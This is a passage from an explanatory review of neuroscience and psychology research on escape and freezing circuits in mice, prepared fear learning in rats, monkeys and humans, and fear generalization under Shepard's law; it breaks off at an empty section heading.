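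Between the two regions, a graded signal about threat becomes a decision to flee. The researchers traced this change to the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences the next. An impulse from a cell in the colliculus has only a weak effect on a cell in the periaqueductal grey, and often none, so a few impulses are not enough to make it fire. But when the colliculus is very active, each impulse strengthens the effect of those that follow it closely, and the collicular cells also excite one another, which prolongs the signal. Together, these effects can make the cells in the periaqueductal grey fire. The weak connection therefore keeps faint or brief signals from starting an escape.

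Silencing experiments supported this account. Injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the upper periaqueductal grey made mice freeze at the disc instead of fleeing. They had evidently still detected the disc, and they explored at normal speed when there was no threat, so they could still see and run. Injecting muscimol into the colliculus abolished most defensive responses, possibly because the mice no longer saw the disc. But blocking the connection between the two regions also impaired escape, which shows that the colliculus contributes through this route.

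The researchers also used optogenetics, in which a virus gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light from an implanted fibre can switch them on or off. Switching on cells in either the colliculus or the periaqueductal grey made mice run. When the researchers silenced the periaqueductal grey in three mice, stimulating the colliculus no longer made them run. The signal for flight therefore passes from the colliculus to the periaqueductal grey, at least when optogenetic stimulation produces it.

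Animals need an escape threshold they can adjust, whereas a weak synapse would set a fixed one. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, describes inhibitory neurons that could provide an adjustable threshold. In slices of brain tissue, these neurons fired about five times a second and kept firing when the researchers blocked their inputs. They inhibited most of the nearby excitatory cells, which would make it harder for a threat signal to start an escape.

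Changing the activity of these inhibitory neurons could raise or lower the threshold for escape. Mice normally fled from a high-contrast disc 88% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the researchers activated the neurons as the disc appeared. With a faint disc, silencing the neurons raised the escape rate from 28% to 78%. Activating them just before the disc appeared made no difference.

The neurons also help to end an escape. When Stempel and colleagues activated them in mice that were already running, the mice often stopped short of the shelter, and when they silenced the neurons, the mice often ran past their usual stopping place. Because the neurons act on cells that receive both visual and auditory signals, they could make a mouse more or less ready to flee from any threat without changing how it detects each one. Such an adjustment would fit Nesse's smoke detector principle, although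 the experiments did not test whether mice set their escape threshold according to the consequences of misses and false alarms.

### The amygdala and the choice between fleeing and freezing

The colliculus also connects, through relay regions, to the amygdala, which contributes to both innate and learned defence. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2015) studied this route in mice without shelter. All eight mice that saw a growing disc overhead froze, three of them after running to a corner. Silencing excitatory cells in the middle layers of the colliculus reduced freezing.

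When the researchers stimulated these cells with no disc present, mice froze for between 20 and 150 seconds and their hearts slowed by about 10%. Some cells in the amygdala responded within 6 to 26 milliseconds. Virus tracers, which spread from neuron to neuron, showed that the signal could travel through the lateral posterior nucleus, part of the thalamus. Stimulating the collicular fibres that end there also caused freezing. But light can send impulses backwards along a stimulated fibre and activate the cell's other connections, so the researchers repeated the test after blocking the thalamic receptors for the fibres' signals. The mice no longer froze, which confirms that the freezing depended on the thalamic relay.

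When muscimol silenced the amygdala, none of the mice froze in response to stimulation. They froze again the next day, after the drug had worn off, so the amygdala is necessary for this artificially produced freezing. Wei and colleagues also report that damage to the amygdala blocked responses to real discs. In Branco's laboratory, mice with a silenced amygdala still fled to a shelter about as often as before, but less vigorously. That test used only four mice and could have missed a moderate effect. The two results may be compatible, because Wei's laboratory mainly measured freezing without a shelter and Branco's measured flight towards one.

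In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared this thalamic route with a second one through the parabigeminal nucleus, a small midbrain region. Of 58 male mice, 44 ran from a growing disc and then froze, while 14 froze straight away. They found two largely separate groups of collicular cells, one connecting to the parabigeminal nucleus and the other to the thalamus. Stimulating the first connection made mice run for about a second and then freeze, while stimulating the second made them freeze at once.

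Recordings could not have revealed this division, because both regions became active when a mouse saw the disc, and their activity looked the same whether it ran or froze. Silencing the parabigeminal nucleus made mice freeze without running, while silencing the thalamic region made every mouse run first. Making cells in the parabigeminal nucleus more excitable raised the share of mice that ran from 67% to 100%, and doing the same in the thalamic region raised the share that only froze from 27% to 60%. Shang and colleagues conclude that the two routes compete.

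This conclusion is hard to reconcile fully with the London work, where silencing the parabigeminal nucleus in three mice did not reduce the escapes caused by stimulating the colliculus. Shang's team blocked the nucleus with a toxin for a long period and showed the mice a disc, while the London researchers silenced it briefly and stimulated the colliculus with light instead of showing a disc. Strong stimulation of the colliculus might start an escape through the periaqueductal grey even if escape from a natural threat normally also requires the parabigeminal nucleus.

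### Two deer mice with different thresholds

Natural selection can change how an animal responds to a threat without changing how it detects one. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two species of deer mice from the lighting experiments. The prairie deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*) lives in dense vegetation, and the oldfield mouse lives in open fields. All the animals were born in the laboratory.

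The researchers showed separate groups of mice an overhead disc at different contrasts, growing five times in succession, and counted how many escaped.

| Contrast of the disc | Prairie deer mice that escaped | Oldfield mice that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Most mice of both species froze at the faintest disc. At medium contrast, nearly all the prairie deer mice ran, but most oldfield mice still froze. Many oldfield mice ran from the highest-contrast disc, though about three quarters of these froze first. The researchers estimate that prairie deer mice switch from freezing to escape at about half the threat intensity that oldfield mice do.

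The difference remained when the researchers removed the shelter, and it also appeared when they played a threatening sound. Twelve of 24 prairie deer mice ran from the sound, compared with one of 19 oldfield mice, while 15 of the oldfield mice froze. The two species are unlikely to have evolved matching differences in their eyes and their ears, so this result suggests that the difference arises in a part of the brain that handles both senses.

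Recordings supported that interpretation. Neurons in the upper colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in both species. After repeated exposure to the disc, both species also had similar numbers of cells in the deep colliculus containing FOS, a protein that neurons make after being active. In the periaqueductal grey, however, prairie deer mice had about 1.5 times as many active cells as oldfield mice at any given level of collicular activity. In further recordings, the activity of these cells rose and fell with running speed in prairie deer mice (a correlation of 0.50) but not in oldfield mice (0.02).

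Baier and colleagues then stimulated the periaqueductal grey with light. This made prairie deer mice speed up more often, whereas oldfield mice tended to slow down. Cells that promote escape and cells that promote freezing lie close together there, so the same light may have activated a different balance of the two in each species. When the researchers partly silenced the region with a drug that affected only cells carrying an added receptor, prairie deer mice took longer to run, and their escape timing became indistinguishable from that of oldfield mice.

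This is good evidence that the periaqueductal grey contributes to the difference between the species, but other regions may contribute too. Both species could still escape when the researchers inhibited the periaqueductal grey, presumably through other neural routes, and later stages of the pathway may also have changed. The researchers suspect that stronger inhibition, from a source they have not yet identified, holds back the escape cells in oldfield mice.

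The different thresholds may suit the animals' habitats. A mouse in long grass can run for cover without being easy to see, while one in an open field attracts attention when it moves. In the earlier inequality, the disadvantage of running may therefore be greater for an oldfield mouse. An oldfield mouse that stays still may have recognised the threat.

### How experience changes the response

An animal's readiness to escape also changes with experience. In Branco's laboratory, repeated exposure to high-contrast discs made mice avoid the part of the arena where the discs appeared. The share of time they spent there fell from 35% to 5%, and they ran for shelter more often even when no disc was present. In Albrecht's study, by contrast, mice responded less and less to a repeated disc.

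At least some of this decline can happen after detection. Wei's team repeatedly stimulated the colliculus with light in the same mice. Its cells responded just as strongly each time, but the response in the amygdala weakened and the mice froze for less time. Because the team used light instead of showing the mice a disc, the experiment could not determine whether the eye or the colliculus also adapts to a repeated image.

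In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, Stephen Lenzi and colleagues (2022) found that mice fled reliably from looming discs after two days of living alone, but could quickly learn that the discs were harmless. This learned suppression of escape lasted for weeks. The mice still fled from a threatening sound in the same place, so they had not simply become less fearful or less able to run. The effect depended on each mouse's history of threats and escapes, and the number of discs it had seen could not explain it.

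Sara Mederos and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, investigated where this learning takes place. Mice needed certain visual areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to learn to suppress their escapes, but not to keep suppressing them afterwards. The learned behaviour depended on inhibitory cells in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a deeper brain region that can hold back escape. During learning, these cells began to respond more strongly to the disc because cannabis-like chemicals made by the brain weakened the inhibition acting on them.

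Researchers who silenced the cortex only after training would have seen no effect and might have concluded that it played no part. In Branco's laboratory, silencing the main visual area of the cortex in untrained mice also left the probability of escape unchanged, although again in only four animals. A mouse can therefore escape without much help from the visual cortex, but needs part of it to learn that a particular threat is harmless.

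### The human colliculus

People also have a superior colliculus, but it receives information from a much larger cortex than in mice. Activity in the human colliculus during a threat could reflect its own detection of approach, or signals from cortical areas that have already identified the object. Researchers can rarely silence parts of a healthy human brain as they do in mice, so most of the evidence in people comes from brain imaging.

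Guo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Human subcortical pathways automatically detect collision trajectory without attention and awareness*, showed 20 people a ball that appeared to be heading either straight at the head or just past it. High-resolution functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through blood flow, showed a stronger response in the colliculus when the ball was on course to hit. The difference was clear even when participants were watching for a colour change elsewhere on the screen. It was not statistically significant when they were judging the ball's path, perhaps because attention increased the response to both kinds of ball.

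These participants all had a working visual cortex, which could have supplied the information, so the researchers also tested people who were blind in half of their visual field because of damage to the main pathway from the eye to the cortex. The colliculus on the damaged side still responded to balls on a collision course in the blind area. People with a stronger response were better at detecting collisions they did not consciously see.

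The human colliculus can therefore respond to approach without the usual input from the main visual pathway, although surviving parts of the cortex may still contribute. The scans did not show that the human circuit matches the one in mice. In the healthy participants, Guo and colleagues found sensitivity to collisions in part of the thalamus, but not in the amygdala or the parabigeminal nucleus. Such small regions are difficult to measure with MRI, so the lack of a detected response is only weak evidence that they are not involved.

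Evidence suggests that the colliculus also receives information about what an object is. Thieu and Kragel (2025), in *The human superior colliculus encodes looming- and object-related visual threat*, scanned 37 adults while they watched 91 video clips of dogs, cats, frogs, spiders and dishes of food, some of which came towards the camera. They passed the same clips through two artificial neural networks, one trained to detect collisions and the other to recognise objects, and tested how well each network's output predicted activity in the colliculus.

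Both networks predicted some of the activity. When the researchers removed what the two had in common, the object network's predictions correlated with the observed activity at 0.107 and the collision network's at 0.027. These effects are small, and the clips varied in content as well as movement, so the comparison does not establish that objects generally matter more to the colliculus than approach. Both kinds of signal were also related to how much fear people reported when they watched the clips again.

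Activity related to objects correlated more strongly with activity in the fusiform gyrus, a cortical area involved in recognising objects, than activity related to looming did. Thieu and Kragel suggest that information about objects may reach the colliculus from the cortex. A correlation cannot show which region influences the other, but they also cite a 2024 study of monkeys in which the colliculus's rapid preference for faces depended on the visual cortex. The evidence suggests that the human colliculus can respond to approach with little help from the cortex, and that it normally combines this response with information about what is approaching.

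Human escape also depends on more than the speed of an approaching image. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, Juliana Sporrer and colleagues (2023) used virtual reality to expose 59 freely moving people to 13 natural threats. Whether and when people fled depended on how soon the threat would reach them, what it was and where it seemed to be heading. They changed their plans when the surroundings changed, and could use actions that were new to them. The researchers argue that human escape is not a fixed reflex. They measured behaviour and not brain activity, so their results do not show how much of this flexibility comes from the cortex and how much from the older circuits that people share with mice.

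## Experiments on which dangers are learned fastest

A looming detector can trigger an escape only once something is approaching. An animal that has learned which sights, sounds or smells come before an attack can act earlier, but it may get very few chances to learn them. Prepared learning would help because one or two encounters could then be enough.

Animals learn some links between cues and outcomes more easily than others. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that animals could learn any such link about equally easily, as long as the cues were equally noticeable. The best-known evidence against this assumption came from research on radiation.

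### Taste with sickness, light with shock

John Garcia and his colleagues were studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. As Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the researchers suspected that the plastic changed the water's taste. When they sweetened the water in the chamber, the rats drank far less of it.

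*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) tested whether rats connect sickness with taste in particular. The rats drank saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats ill, while others received an electric shock to the feet. After several sessions, the researchers tested the rats' reactions to the taste alone and to the light and noise alone.

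| Cue tested | Rats that became ill after drinking | Rats that received a shock after drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | Strong avoidance | Little avoidance |
| Light and noise | Little avoidance | Strong avoidance |

Which cue the rats avoided more depended on the punishment. A more noticeable taste alone would have made both groups avoid the taste more than the light and noise, and a stronger punishment alone would have made the sick rats avoid both cues more than the shocked rats did. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets, and rats connected shock with the pellets' size and illness with their taste.

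However, the 1966 experiment had no control groups, so it couldn't rule out that a shock makes a rat wary of any light or noise for a while, even one never paired with the shock. Domjan and Van Miller found that rats did avoid an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes after one. Illness also briefly made them avoid an unfamiliar taste.

Miller and Domjan therefore designed an experiment to rule out temporary wariness as the explanation. Each rat experienced either a light or a sweet taste once, followed by either illness or shock. The next day, it received the other punishment with no cue, so all these rats had experienced both. When tested four days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before shock, and the taste if it had come before illness. Rats given the other two combinations showed no sign of having learned them.

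Domjan and his colleagues tested one-day-old rats because adult rats might have learned from months of meals that food affects the stomach and lights do not. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard surface in place of light and noise. The pups connected taste with illness and the cardboard with shock, but not the reverse. They could have had very little experience of either connection, so the bias is probably inherited.

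### Seligman's hypothesis

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared each species to learn some associations more easily than others. In 1971 he applied this idea to phobias. Many people intensely fear snakes, spiders or heights, but few have such a fear of hammers or electrical sockets, which can also injure them. Seligman suggested that people inherit a readiness to fear what threatened their distant ancestors.

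*Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* summarises the three predictions of Seligman's hypothesis as faster learning, slower extinction and immunity to instruction. Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the cue keeps appearing without the unpleasant event. If Seligman was right, someone could come to fear snakes after one bad experience, stay afraid through many harmless encounters, and still be afraid of a particular snake after being told it was safe.

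The content of phobias seems to fit the idea that some fears are inherited. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) describes three studies of patients in London, Scotland and Sri Lanka, in which raters judged that most of the patients' phobias concerned things that were probably dangerous to people before modern technology. But most people who have a phobia also grew up hearing frightening stories about snakes, long before they met one. To separate inheritance from culture, researchers needed subjects who knew nothing about snakes.

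### Monkeys that watched edited videos

Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied rhesus monkeys reared in a laboratory. Most of these monkeys were not afraid of snakes at first, but they quickly became very afraid after watching a wild-reared monkey react fearfully to one. This showed that monkeys can learn a fear by observation, but not that they learn to fear snakes more readily than other things.

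Observers learn more from a more frightened monkey, so a fair comparison needed a monkey that seemed equally frightened of a snake and of a flower. Since no monkey would naturally react this way, Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, edited video to show it. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the image of the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Both versions showed exactly the same grimaces and retreats, so only the object differed.

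The 22 observer monkeys in the first experiment had no previous experience of snakes or flowers. Before seeing any video, they reached over toy snakes and flowers to get food as readily as they reached over wooden blocks. Each then watched one version of the videos in 12 sessions over three to four weeks, seeing 144 one-minute displays of fear.

Afterwards, monkeys that had watched the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as clutching the cage or looking away. Monkeys that had watched the flower version still reached quickly over flowers. The flowers were brighter than the snakes, and the toy snakes didn't move, so the difference was not due to the flowers being hard to see. In an earlier experiment, Cook and Mineka had found that monkeys took about as long to learn that a flower on the screen signalled a reward as to learn that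 a snake did.

In the second experiment, 20 other monkeys watched videos, and this time each video showed both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey that feared the crocodile and stayed calm near the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. Only the first group became afraid, and only of the crocodile. If seeing a frightened monkey had simply made observers nervous about reptiles, the second group should have feared the crocodile too, because it saw the same crocodile and the same amount of fear.

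This is strong evidence for an inherited bias in learning. The observers had heard no stories about snakes, and the editing removed any difference in how frightened the other monkey looked. The observers had reached calmly over the snakes and the crocodile at the start, so they had inherited a readiness to acquire the fear but not the fear itself. Carruthers counts biases of this kind as innate.

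The experiments are less informative about which features the monkeys recognised. They included only two kinds of reptile, one kind of flower and one furry animal, so the important feature could have been the outline, the texture or something else. Cook and Mineka could rule out sliminess and sudden movement, two reasons people often give for fearing an animal, because the toys had neither. There is also little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys. Wild-reared monkeys fear toy crocodiles, but their fear of snakes could have spread to a similar shape. Cook and Mineka suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but would not have hunted monkeys, and testing primate species that evolved where no dangerous snakes lived.

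### The fear module

Öhman and Mineka used the monkey experiments and research on people to argue that mammals have an evolved "fear module", a partly independent system for detecting and learning about threats. In their account, it responds most readily to dangers that were common during evolution. It responds automatically, even if the person has not consciously noticed the danger, and conscious reasoning has little influence on it once it is active. It also has its own brain circuit, centred on the amygdala.

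Much of the human evidence comes from experiments that Arne Öhman's group began in the 1970s. Volunteers saw pictures and received electric shocks that were uncomfortable but not painful. The researchers measured how well the volunteers' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating. In a 1975 experiment, one shock was enough to make volunteers keep responding to pictures of snakes or spiders after the shocks stopped, while five shocks did not produce a lasting response to neutral pictures.

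Later versions controlled for the possibility that shocks make people jumpy about snakes in general. Each volunteer saw two pictures of the same type, such as a snake and a spider, but a shock followed only one of them. The difference between the responses to the two pictures measures what the person learned about the one paired with the shock. This difference lasted longer after the shocks stopped with snakes and spiders than with flowers and mushrooms.

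In these experiments, volunteers learned about both types of picture equally fast and differed only in how slowly they lost the response. In the monkeys, by contrast, the stimulus affected whether they learned the fear at all. Öhman and Mineka suggest that people learned every pairing so quickly that the experiment could not reveal a difference in speed. Skin conductance is also an imperfect measure of fear, because it rises with attention and interest too. Heart rate is better evidence. After conditioning, it rose in response to snakes and spiders but slowed for neutral pictures, as it does when people are only paying attention.

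### How well the human results replicate

In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments, with 1,887 participants, that compared how quickly responses to snakes or spiders and responses to neutral pictures extinguished. Only 10 found significantly slower extinction for snakes and spiders. Åhs and colleagues concluded that preparedness does not explain where specific phobias come from. They also suspected that journals had been more willing to publish the early positive results.

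Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objected that counting significant results can make a real effect look absent, because small experiments usually miss small effects. He treated six experiments from one paper as a single test, removed a study that had not tested the hypothesis, and reclassified another as positive. This left 11 significant results out of 26.

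He then examined the *p*-values of those 11 results. If researchers had obtained the results by chance and left the failures unpublished, the *p*-values should be spread evenly below the usual cut-off of 0.05, whereas a real effect should put more of them close to zero. Del Giudice found more very low values than chance would produce, which suggests that at least some of the results reflect a real effect.

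That effect is probably small. When Del Giudice left out the work of Öhman's group, the type of picture accounted for about 1% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Detecting this reliably would take between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures are related. The typical experiment had 54, which gave it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting the effect. The share of positive results that Åhs and colleagues counted is therefore roughly what a small, real effect would produce. Del Giudice accepts that the effect may be too weak to explain phobias, and recommends a large experiment with a plan registered in advance.

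There is less support for the claim that reasoning cannot change such fears. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, conditioned people to fear pictures and then told them that there would be no more shocks. Their second experiment found inconclusive evidence that the response to snakes and spiders persisted after this instruction. The third compared snakes and spiders with pointed guns, and the instruction reduced the response to both by similar amounts. The researchers favour a cultural explanation. Their results are good evidence against a system that ignores instruction, but people could inherit a readiness to learn a fear and still lose that fear when told they are safe. A cultural explanation also cannot account for Cook and Mineka's findings in monkeys.

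Slower extinction may not be specific to threats. *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) combined four experiments with 247 participants. The pictures were threatening (angry faces or snakes), pleasant (babies, happy faces or erotic images) or neutral. After a picture had signalled shocks, the learned response lasted longer for threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and the difference was almost the same for both. Stussi proposes that people learn differently about anything that matters to them, whether good or bad.

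He used a simple model to find out which part of learning differed. Let *V* be how strongly a person expects a shock after a picture, and let *R* be 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it does not. After each picture, the expectation changes by a fraction of the error:

new *V* = *V* + η × (*R* − *V*).

The fraction η is the learning rate. The best-fitting version of the model used one rate when the outcome was worse than the person expected and another when it was better. During extinction *R* is always 0, so each harmless picture multiplies *V* by (1 − η). If *V* starts at 0.8, six harmless pictures lower it to about 0.09 when the second rate is 0.3, but only to about 0.43 when that rate is 0.1.

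These numbers are only illustrations, but Stussi did find a lower second rate for threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and no evidence that the first rate differed. On this account, people learn no more from a shock that follows a picture of a snake than from one that follows a neutral picture, but they learn less each time the snake appears without a shock. In Nesse's terms, a slow second rate produces more false alarms and fewer misses. However, most of the evidence about threats comes from angry faces. Only one of the four experiments used snakes, and all its participants were men.

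### Infants who notice snakes without fearing them

An inherited bias might affect what an animal notices, and the animal might then learn the fear in the ordinary way. A child who looks at a snake sooner and for longer has more opportunity to connect it with a parent's scream. *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (Sotala, 2020) quotes a paper arguing that people learn to fear snakes through the same central mechanisms by which they learn to fear anything else, but that earlier stages of perception draw their attention to snakes without any learning.

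Infants can help test this because they have had little time to learn about snakes. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache reported in 2010 that infants aged 8 to 14 months turned to look at pictures of snakes faster than at pictures of flowers. David Rakison and Jaime Derringer found in 2008 that five-month-olds looked longer at a simple drawing of a spider than at the same parts scrambled. Gallup and Wozny (2024) interpret such studies as evidence that people are born with a visual template for snakes, but accept that the fear itself is learned.

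Infants who notice snakes do not seem to be afraid of them. In a 2009 study by DeLoache and LoBue, nine- to ten-month-old infants reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. LoBue and Karen Adolph argued in a 2019 review that psychologists have often mistaken other reactions for fear. An infant may stare at a snake because its shape or movement is unusual. Later behaviour depends heavily on the situation and on what the child has learned.

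In the same 2009 study, infants of 7 to 18 months looked longer at a film of a snake when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. They did not do this with other animals, which suggests that they connected snakes in particular with fear. Attention alone does not easily explain this result. The effect disappeared with still photographs, so movement seemed to matter. But Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear toy snakes that did not move. The two species may respond to different features, or the monkeys may have needed less information because they saw so many displays of fear.

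Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues (2017) measured the pupils of six-month-olds to look for a bodily reaction. The infants' pupils widened more when they saw spiders than when they saw flowers, and more for snakes than for fish. The researchers concluded that spiders and snakes cause arousal before infants have had much chance to learn that they are dangerous, and that this arousal may prepare infants to develop a fear of them. But pupils also widen when a person is interested or concentrating, so the result is also consistent with LoBue and Adolph's account.

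The advantage in noticing snakes continues into adulthood, at least in how quickly people look at them. *Visual and behavioral responses to social and non-social threats* tested adults at three sites and found that they looked at snakes and angry faces sooner than at harmless alternatives, but were not significantly quicker to report them by pressing a button. A bias in attention may therefore make little difference to what someone does next.

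Attention probably explains part of prepared learning, but it explains the monkeys' results less well. If the monkeys had learned faster only because they watched the snakes more closely, they should also have learned faster when a snake signalled food, and they did not. Cook and Mineka could not check directly how closely the observer monkeys watched, because the screen blocked their view of them during the videos. Both the monkeys and the infants started out without obvious fear, so a bias in attention or learning can exist before the fear does.

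### Guns, sockets and cars

If selection shaped what people learn to fear, it should have had little effect on fear of guns and electricity, which are too recent for selection to have acted on much. Öhman and Mineka describe three experiments that tested this by comparing modern dangers with snakes. The modern dangers are a useful control because people know they are dangerous, which is not true of flowers or mushrooms.

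In 1981 Hugdahl and Kärker found that responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer during extinction than responses to electrical sockets, even though the punishment was an electric shock. E. W. Cook, Hodes and Lang found a similar result in 1986 with snakes and guns, using a loud noise instead of a shock. But in that comparison, responses to snakes did not last significantly longer than responses to household objects, so it is weak evidence for a special sensitivity to snakes.

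Hugdahl and Johnsen reported in 1989 that fear conditioning can be as strong for a modern danger as for an ancient one. They showed people pictures of snakes and guns aimed either at the viewer or to one side, and followed some of the pictures with a shock or a loud noise. Conditioning was strongest when a snake facing the viewer was followed by a shock and when a gun pointing at the viewer was followed by a noise. The two effects were statistically equivalent. As with Garcia and Koelling's rats, the result depended on whether the outcome fit the cue, but people could not have inherited an association between guns and loud noises.

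Öhman and Mineka doubt that this was entirely new learning. People already responded strongly to the pointed guns before any noise followed. When the noise followed only guns that pointed to the side, people still responded more to guns that pointed at them. The noise may therefore have strengthened a fear people already had from films and news reports. That would still mean culture alone can make a picture as alarming as a snake, which Öhman and Mineka accept is possible.

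They also accept that a severe accident, or many unpleasant experiences, can make someone strongly afraid of motor vehicles, as sometimes happens in post-traumatic stress disorder. The three experiments did not test cars, so their results cannot show whether a minor accident would have the same effect as a minor encounter with a snake. But most people ride in cars daily without harm, and each safe journey is an extinction trial. A person who relied on inherited biases would have no particular reason to fear a car and would have to learn the danger from accidents or from other people.

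## Experiments on how a learned fear spreads

A driver who becomes afraid after a crash will probably never be in the same car on the same road again, so the fear can protect the driver only if it spreads to similar situations. If it spreads to every journey, it becomes a burden. How much an animal gains from one bad experience therefore depends on fear generalization, the spread of a learned fear to new situations.

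### Generalization gradients

To measure how far a response spreads, researchers train an animal with one stimulus, test it with a graded series of similar ones, and plot how strongly it responds to each. The resulting curve, called a generalization gradient, usually peaks at the trained stimulus and falls on either side. A shallow gradient means the response has spread widely.

In a classic 1956 experiment, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured how a learned response spreads, using food instead of fear. They taught pigeons to peck at a light of one colour and then varied the wavelength. The pigeons pecked less as the light moved further from the trained colour. They apparently responded to lights they could tell apart from the original, not only to ones they mistook for it. Pigeons see colour well, and Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) point out in *Fear Generalization and Anxiety* that the pecking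 fell smoothly, with no sharp drop where one perceived colour gives way to another. Dunsmoor and Paz also describe cats that responded to a wide range of sounds after losing their auditory cortex but could still distinguish tones of different frequency.

In *Generalization of conditioned fear-potentiated startle in humans*, Lissek, Biggs and colleagues (2008) adapted the method to human fear. Twenty healthy adults saw rings between 2 and 4.7 inches across. For half of them, the largest ring ended in an uncomfortable shock to the wrist on 9 of 12 training trials, while the smallest never did. The other half had the opposite arrangement. In the test, the researchers added eight rings of intermediate size, none followed by a shock. They also played sudden bursts of noise and measured how hard people blinked, because fear strengthens this startle reflex.

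People startled most at the ring paired with a shock. They also startled more at the two sizes closest to it than at the safe ring. The next two sizes produced a weaker increase that narrowly missed the researchers' strict standard for significance, and the other four produced no reliable increase.

### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalization follows a single law:

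*g*(*d*) = exp(−*kd*).

Here *g*(*d*) is the response to a new stimulus as a fraction of the response to the trained one, *d* is the psychological distance between the two stimuli, and *k* determines how quickly the response falls with distance. Each extra unit of distance reduces the response by the same proportion.

Shepard derived the law from uncertainty about how far a consequence extends. A bird that gets sick after eating an orange berry does not know which other colours of berry are poisonous. Shepard and Kannappan explain that the theory assumes the animal takes the first stimulus to belong to a "consequential region", a set of stimuli with the same consequence, but does not know the region's location, size or shape.

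The simplest case has one dimension, such as colour. Suppose the poisonous region has length *s*, and the first berry is equally likely to lie anywhere inside it. A second berry at distance *d* is then poisonous with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. If the region is 10 units long, for instance, a berry 4 units away has a 60% chance of being poisonous. Because the bird does not know *s*, it has to average over all the possible lengths. If their probability density is *k*²*s* exp(−*ks*), the average is

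∫ (1 − *d*/*s*) × *k*²*s* exp(−*ks*) d*s* = exp(−*kd*),

with the integral running from *s* = *d* to infinity. Other plausible distributions give curves close to this one. The average length in this distribution is 2/*k*, so an animal that expects dangers to extend widely has a small *k* and a shallow gradient.

The table shows how much more people startled at each pair of Lissek's rings than at the safe ring, as a percentage of the increase for the shocked ring. The last two columns give the predictions of Shepard's law for two values of *k*, using the average distance of each pair.

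| Distance from the shocked ring | Measured increase in startle | Prediction with *k* = 0.3 | Prediction with *k* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 steps | 63% | 64% | 80% |
| 3–4 steps | 35% | 35% | 59% |
| 5–6 steps | 15% | 19% | 44% |
| 7–8 steps | 22% | 11% | 32% |

A *k* of 0.3 fits most of the measurements well and corresponds to a dangerous region about 7 steps long on average. Halving *k* doubles that length to about 13. This is only an illustration, because it uses averages from 20 people and assumes that each step in size looks equally large. A person's actions also depend on how small a chance of harm they act on. With a threshold of 1%, which can follow from the earlier cost rule, they would avoid even a ring nine steps away at either value of *k* until it proved safe.

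Psychological distance can differ from any physical measurement. Red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see them as more alike than red and green. Shepard estimated psychological distances with multidimensional scaling, which maps stimuli so that the ones subjects confuse more often are closer together. On such maps, generalization falls almost exponentially with distance. This law does not determine the map, so it is not enough to predict whether an animal will treat an unfamiliar predator as similar to one it knows.

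### Fear of a category

People can also connect things through concepts. Joseph Dunsmoor, Alex Martin and Kevin LaBar (2012) showed volunteers varied pictures of animals and tools. Some pictures from one category came with shocks, and none from the other did. The volunteers came to expect shocks from the whole category, and their skin conductance rose more for pictures from it. *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues* cites such experiments as evidence that fear can spread from individual examples to a category.

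Visual resemblance may still contribute, since most animals have eyes and legs and most tools do not. The volunteers also saw many examples, so the experiment shows that people can learn to fear a category, but it does not show how far fear spreads from one member of it.

Fear seems to spread further from typical members of a category than from atypical ones. In a 2014 experiment by Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy, people who learned to fear typical members also feared atypical ones, but fear of atypical members did not spread to typical ones in the same way. People reason about facts similarly. If they learn that sparrows have a certain bone, they readily conclude that ostriches do too, but they are less willing to infer the reverse.

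Shepard's formula with a single *k* cannot produce this difference, because the distance between sparrow and ostrich is the same in both directions. His underlying idea might explain it, if people assume that what is true of a sparrow applies to a larger region than what is true of an ostrich. How well one bad experience prepares a person for other dangers may therefore depend on how typical the first danger was.

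### Safe neighbours and peak shift

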